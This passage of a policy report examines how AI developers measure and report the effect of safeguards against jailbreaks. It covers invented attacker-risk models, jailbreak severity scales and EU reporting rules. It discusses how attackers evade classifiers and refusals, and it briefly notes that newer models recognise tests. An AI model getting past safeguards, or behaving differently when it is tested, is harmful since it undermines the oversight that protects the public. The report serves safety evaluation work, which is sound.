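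The developer calculates $R$ once with $p_{\text{post}}$ and once with $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance of success without any AI assistant. The difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's own formula for the no-AI case uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, which must be a misprint, since its definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.)

The estimate holds only if several other claims are true. The model must have no other route to the same kind of harm, the test requests must resemble those of real attackers, and the red team must be at least as skilled as those attackers. The model must also behave the same way in the test as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues defended this last claim in 2025, partly on the grounds that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Newer models often recognise tests, so a developer would now need fresh evidence to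 support it.

### Two companies with invented numbers

The following example simplifies the model, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the same kind of attack. Of these, 800 give up after 10 weeks and 200 after 40. Each week of useful work adds 0.01 percentage points to a person's chance of success without AI, and 0.1 points with an unguarded AI model. About 1.6 people a year then succeed without AI, and about 16 with the unguarded AI model.

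Company A relies on a classifier that it retrains every day, so attackers have to keep finding new ways past it and spend four weeks on evasion for every week of useful work. Company B relies on trained refusals. Attackers need 28 weeks to find a jailbreak, which then works on every request.

A framework should also assume that anyone who would do better without the AI works without it. Clymer and colleagues' model doesn't make this assumption, and without it Company B would get credit for wasting the time of people who never find the jailbreak.

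With Company A's model, the short-term attackers get 2 useful weeks each and the persistent ones get 8, so the expected number of successes is

$$800 \times 0.2\% + 200 \times 0.8\% = 3.2$$

With Company B's model, the short-term attackers give up on the AI and have a 0.1% chance each. The persistent ones have 12 weeks left after finding the jailbreak:

$$800 \times 0.1\% + 200 \times 1.2\% = 3.2$$

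Both companies therefore add 1.6 successes a year to the 1.6 that would have happened anyway. If the limit is 2 added successes a year, both pass. The table shows how many successes each company adds when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Twice as many people attempt it | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Attackers evade the safeguards in half the time | 3.7 | 4.4 |
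| The unguarded model helps twice as much | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Attackers persist twice as long | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak | about 1.6 | 14.4 |

The most important assumption is that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If someone publishes one for Company B's model, the model's added harm rises ninefold, to the level it would have without safeguards. Company A patches a published jailbreak within a day, so its figure hardly changes. The estimated number of attempts could also be wrong by a factor of nine, because nobody can count them, but that error would change both figures by the same factor and leave the comparison unchanged.

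The passing results are also sensitive to the inputs. Both companies were 20% below the limit, but doubling any of the first four inputs puts both above it.

Clymer and colleagues deal with published jailbreaks by setting a deadline for the developer's response. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the limit because attackers needed months to make use of the jailbreak. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. Company B could promise to do the same if it could retrain its refusals that fast. The promise would not help against harm that takes only a few days, a problem the researchers leave open. A developer that has published its weights also can't restrict access.

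The same model can cover training-data filtering, which makes the AI's help less useful rather than slower to get. Suppose Company C has no other safeguards, but its data filter cuts the benefit of a useful week from 0.1 to 0.02 percentage points. Company C then also adds 1.6 successes a year. A published jailbreak wouldn't change that number, but a published collection of the documents the filter removed might. All three mitigations have the same estimated effect in the same unit, but each estimate depends on a different assumption.

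The weak point is the inputs, because experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage. Their estimates can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial showed. Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend choosing assumptions that overstate the risk.

Overstating the risk is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it makes comparisons between companies harder. If one company's estimate is twice the true risk and another's is five times the true risk, the second could report a higher figure and still have the safer product. To make comparison possible, companies would need to publish their best estimates as well as their cautious ones.

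### Rating one jailbreak at a time

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a simpler common measure. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
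| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a huge computing budget, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for gain and scope measure severity, and the two for ease measure likelihood. Adding them gives a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how low or high the rating can be, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

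Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July 2026. It adds up four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

Both scales measure gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw that month, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be rated level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

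A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor way to track whether a company's safeguards are improving, because a rating can fall when a competitor releases a badly protected model. Tracking progress requires a fixed baseline, such as the same model without its safeguards.

According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum's framework rates only successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't cover biological weapons or harm that a model causes without an attacker. Each rating describes one known attack and doesn't measure how many others failed or remain undiscovered, so a company with no rated jailbreaks may have either strong safeguards or few testers. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet.

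### What regulators ask companies to show

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to use mitigations that, given how it releases the model, are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

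Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- a safety margin that allows for people getting around the mitigations or switching them off;
- a comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities;
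- a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations;
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test.

The comparison comes close to the missing baseline, but it covers all the mitigations together, so it needn't show what any one of them contributes. The Code also accepts risk estimates in words, so a company could report that its mitigations reduced a risk from "critical" to "moderate" without giving a failure rate. Companies send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

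Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version of a model and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model are exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. With this access, an outsider could measure a baseline instead of depending on the company for it.

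One of the recitals that set out the Code's principles recognises that a company may achieve equal or better safety by a more efficient method, and that such methods deserve wider adoption. The recital doesn't give an equivalence margin, which would define how close two outcomes must be to count as equal.

Laws can also build on companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria and notes that new legislation increasingly incorporates them into reporting requirements. When an American state takes this approach, the amount of evidence it gets depends largely on what each company has promised to measure.

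Those promises are often vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear statements of who makes decisions.

### The parts of a full framework

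Two companies can report the same effect for their mitigations even though one prevents far more harm than the other. Each part of the framework below prevents one cause of this mismatch.

| Part | What a company would report | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat and user | Who attacks, what they want and which version of the product they use | Partly: the Institute's steps ask for it, but companies define harm differently |
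| Baseline | The same tests without the mitigations | Partly: EU signatories compare risks for the regulator, but few companies publish results |
| Removing one layer at a time | Results with each mitigation switched off | Rarely: Anthropic did it for its classifiers |
| Attacker budget | Success by hours or money spent | Partly: outside testers measure it in different ways |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests blocked at the same settings | Yes, though with no shared definition of "legitimate" |
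| Shared failures | How often several layers miss the same request | In research |
| Tamper resistance, if the weights are public | Training needed to undo the mitigation | In research; the EU Code mentions fine-tuning attacks |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and a margin fixed in advance | Methods exist, but companies seldom use them |
| Independent testing | Results from outsiders with access to the baseline | Partly: most outsiders can test only finished products |
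| Retesting | New results after each important change | Partly: there are public trackers, and EU signatories commit to updates |

Most of these parts already exist somewhere, but no company publishes all of them for one product. For a model with runtime filters, producing nearly all of them would take less work than it might appear from the table. Suppose a company has its finished model, a helpful-only version of it, an input filter and an output filter. It can combine these in $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ ways without training anything new. It could test each combination on 4,200 plain harmful requests, 4,200 prepared attacks and 4,200 harmless requests, for a total of about 100,000 answers.

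These eight runs would measure the baseline, the effect of each filter, over-refusal and some of the shared failures. They wouldn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of constitutional AI, or measure data filtering. Doing either would require training more models, perhaps at a smaller scale.

#### Two baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that may benefit from common practice. The choice is difficult partly because people want to know two different things. They can see what the safeguards do by comparing a model with and without them, but to see how much releasing the model adds to the danger, they need to compare it with the other tools an attacker could use. A company should report both comparisons, since blocked attackers may switch to another tool.

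#### Budgets and settings

A single attack success rate doesn't show how quickly safeguards give way. iAfrica reports, for example, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tracker. A curve of attack success after one, ten and 100 hours would be more useful. It would also show the difference between Companies A and B, which isn't visible in the annual total.

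Attack and over-refusal results have to come from the same settings. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cyber classifiers, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. If the settings could differ, a company could report attack results from a test with a wide margin and over-refusal results from a product with a narrow one.

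For the same reason, results should cover each form in which a company offers a model. A single score for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would be wrong for at least one of them.

#### Finding shared failures

Testers can't measure how much two layers overlap if the first blocks a request before it reaches the second, as happened with Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test. A company can avoid this in its own tests by running every layer on every request, including those another layer would block. It can then count how many requests both layers in each pair miss. It still has to test attacks on the full system.

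#### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights needs a different report. Runtime filters don't protect downloaded copies, so the report mainly needs to measure how much training, data and money it takes to restore a dangerous ability, and how well the model uses dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Retesting is also less useful because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Tests before release therefore have to allow for attackers who will have years to work on the model.

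#### Outsiders and retesting

Independent testing only improves safeguards if the company hears about the failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, and call for a reporting system like the one built for cybersecurity decades ago. Such reports could also trigger retesting. New model versions, changes to a filter's settings and newly published attacks should each prompt another test. Testing only once a year would be too slow for a company in B's position, whose risk jumps on the day someone publishes a jailbreak.

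### One common standard or separate safety cases

A common standard would have every company take the same tests and perhaps meet the same limits. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, argues for one in biology. It recommends shared benchmarks with separate results for each kind of biological risk, reporting of false-positive rates, and requirements that tighten as models become more useful to attackers. It also recommends access programmes for vetted scientists, with extra oversight where a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

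The report sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from the whole set of safeguards, including access controls and monitoring. A level would be easy for a buyer or regulator to use. But combining the results means deciding how much weight to give each safeguard and each type of attacker, and two products at the same level could fail in different circumstances. Publishing the separate results alongside the level would be safer.

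A fixed standard can also become too easy. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* calls FAR.AI's Minimal Standard "a floor, not a ceiling".

A safety case suits the particular product better and links its test results to harm. The Institute's summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the example as one possible route for developers to adapt to their circumstances. However, this flexibility lets a company choose the attackers, the requests and the assumptions. In the invented example, changing one assumption moved Company B from below the limit to seven times above it. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the more convenient assumption without falsifying any test results.

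The two approaches are compatible if companies standardise their measurements and keep their arguments separate. Companies A and B could test the same requests, use the same grader and publish how long attackers need to get past their safeguards. Each could then write a safety case suited to its own product. A regulator could use the published measurements, but not the companies' conclusions alone, to put both companies into one model with the same assumptions about attackers and see whether the ranking changes.

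Companies could start with chemical and biological weapons, where they largely agree on what to block. In cybersecurity, the Forum's draft shows that they are at least trying to agree on how serious a successful jailbreak is.

Common measurements still wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The Forum's 2025 report acknowledges that this requires public discussion and a wide range of views. Under the EU Code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could measure the same risk, reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model, and both comply.
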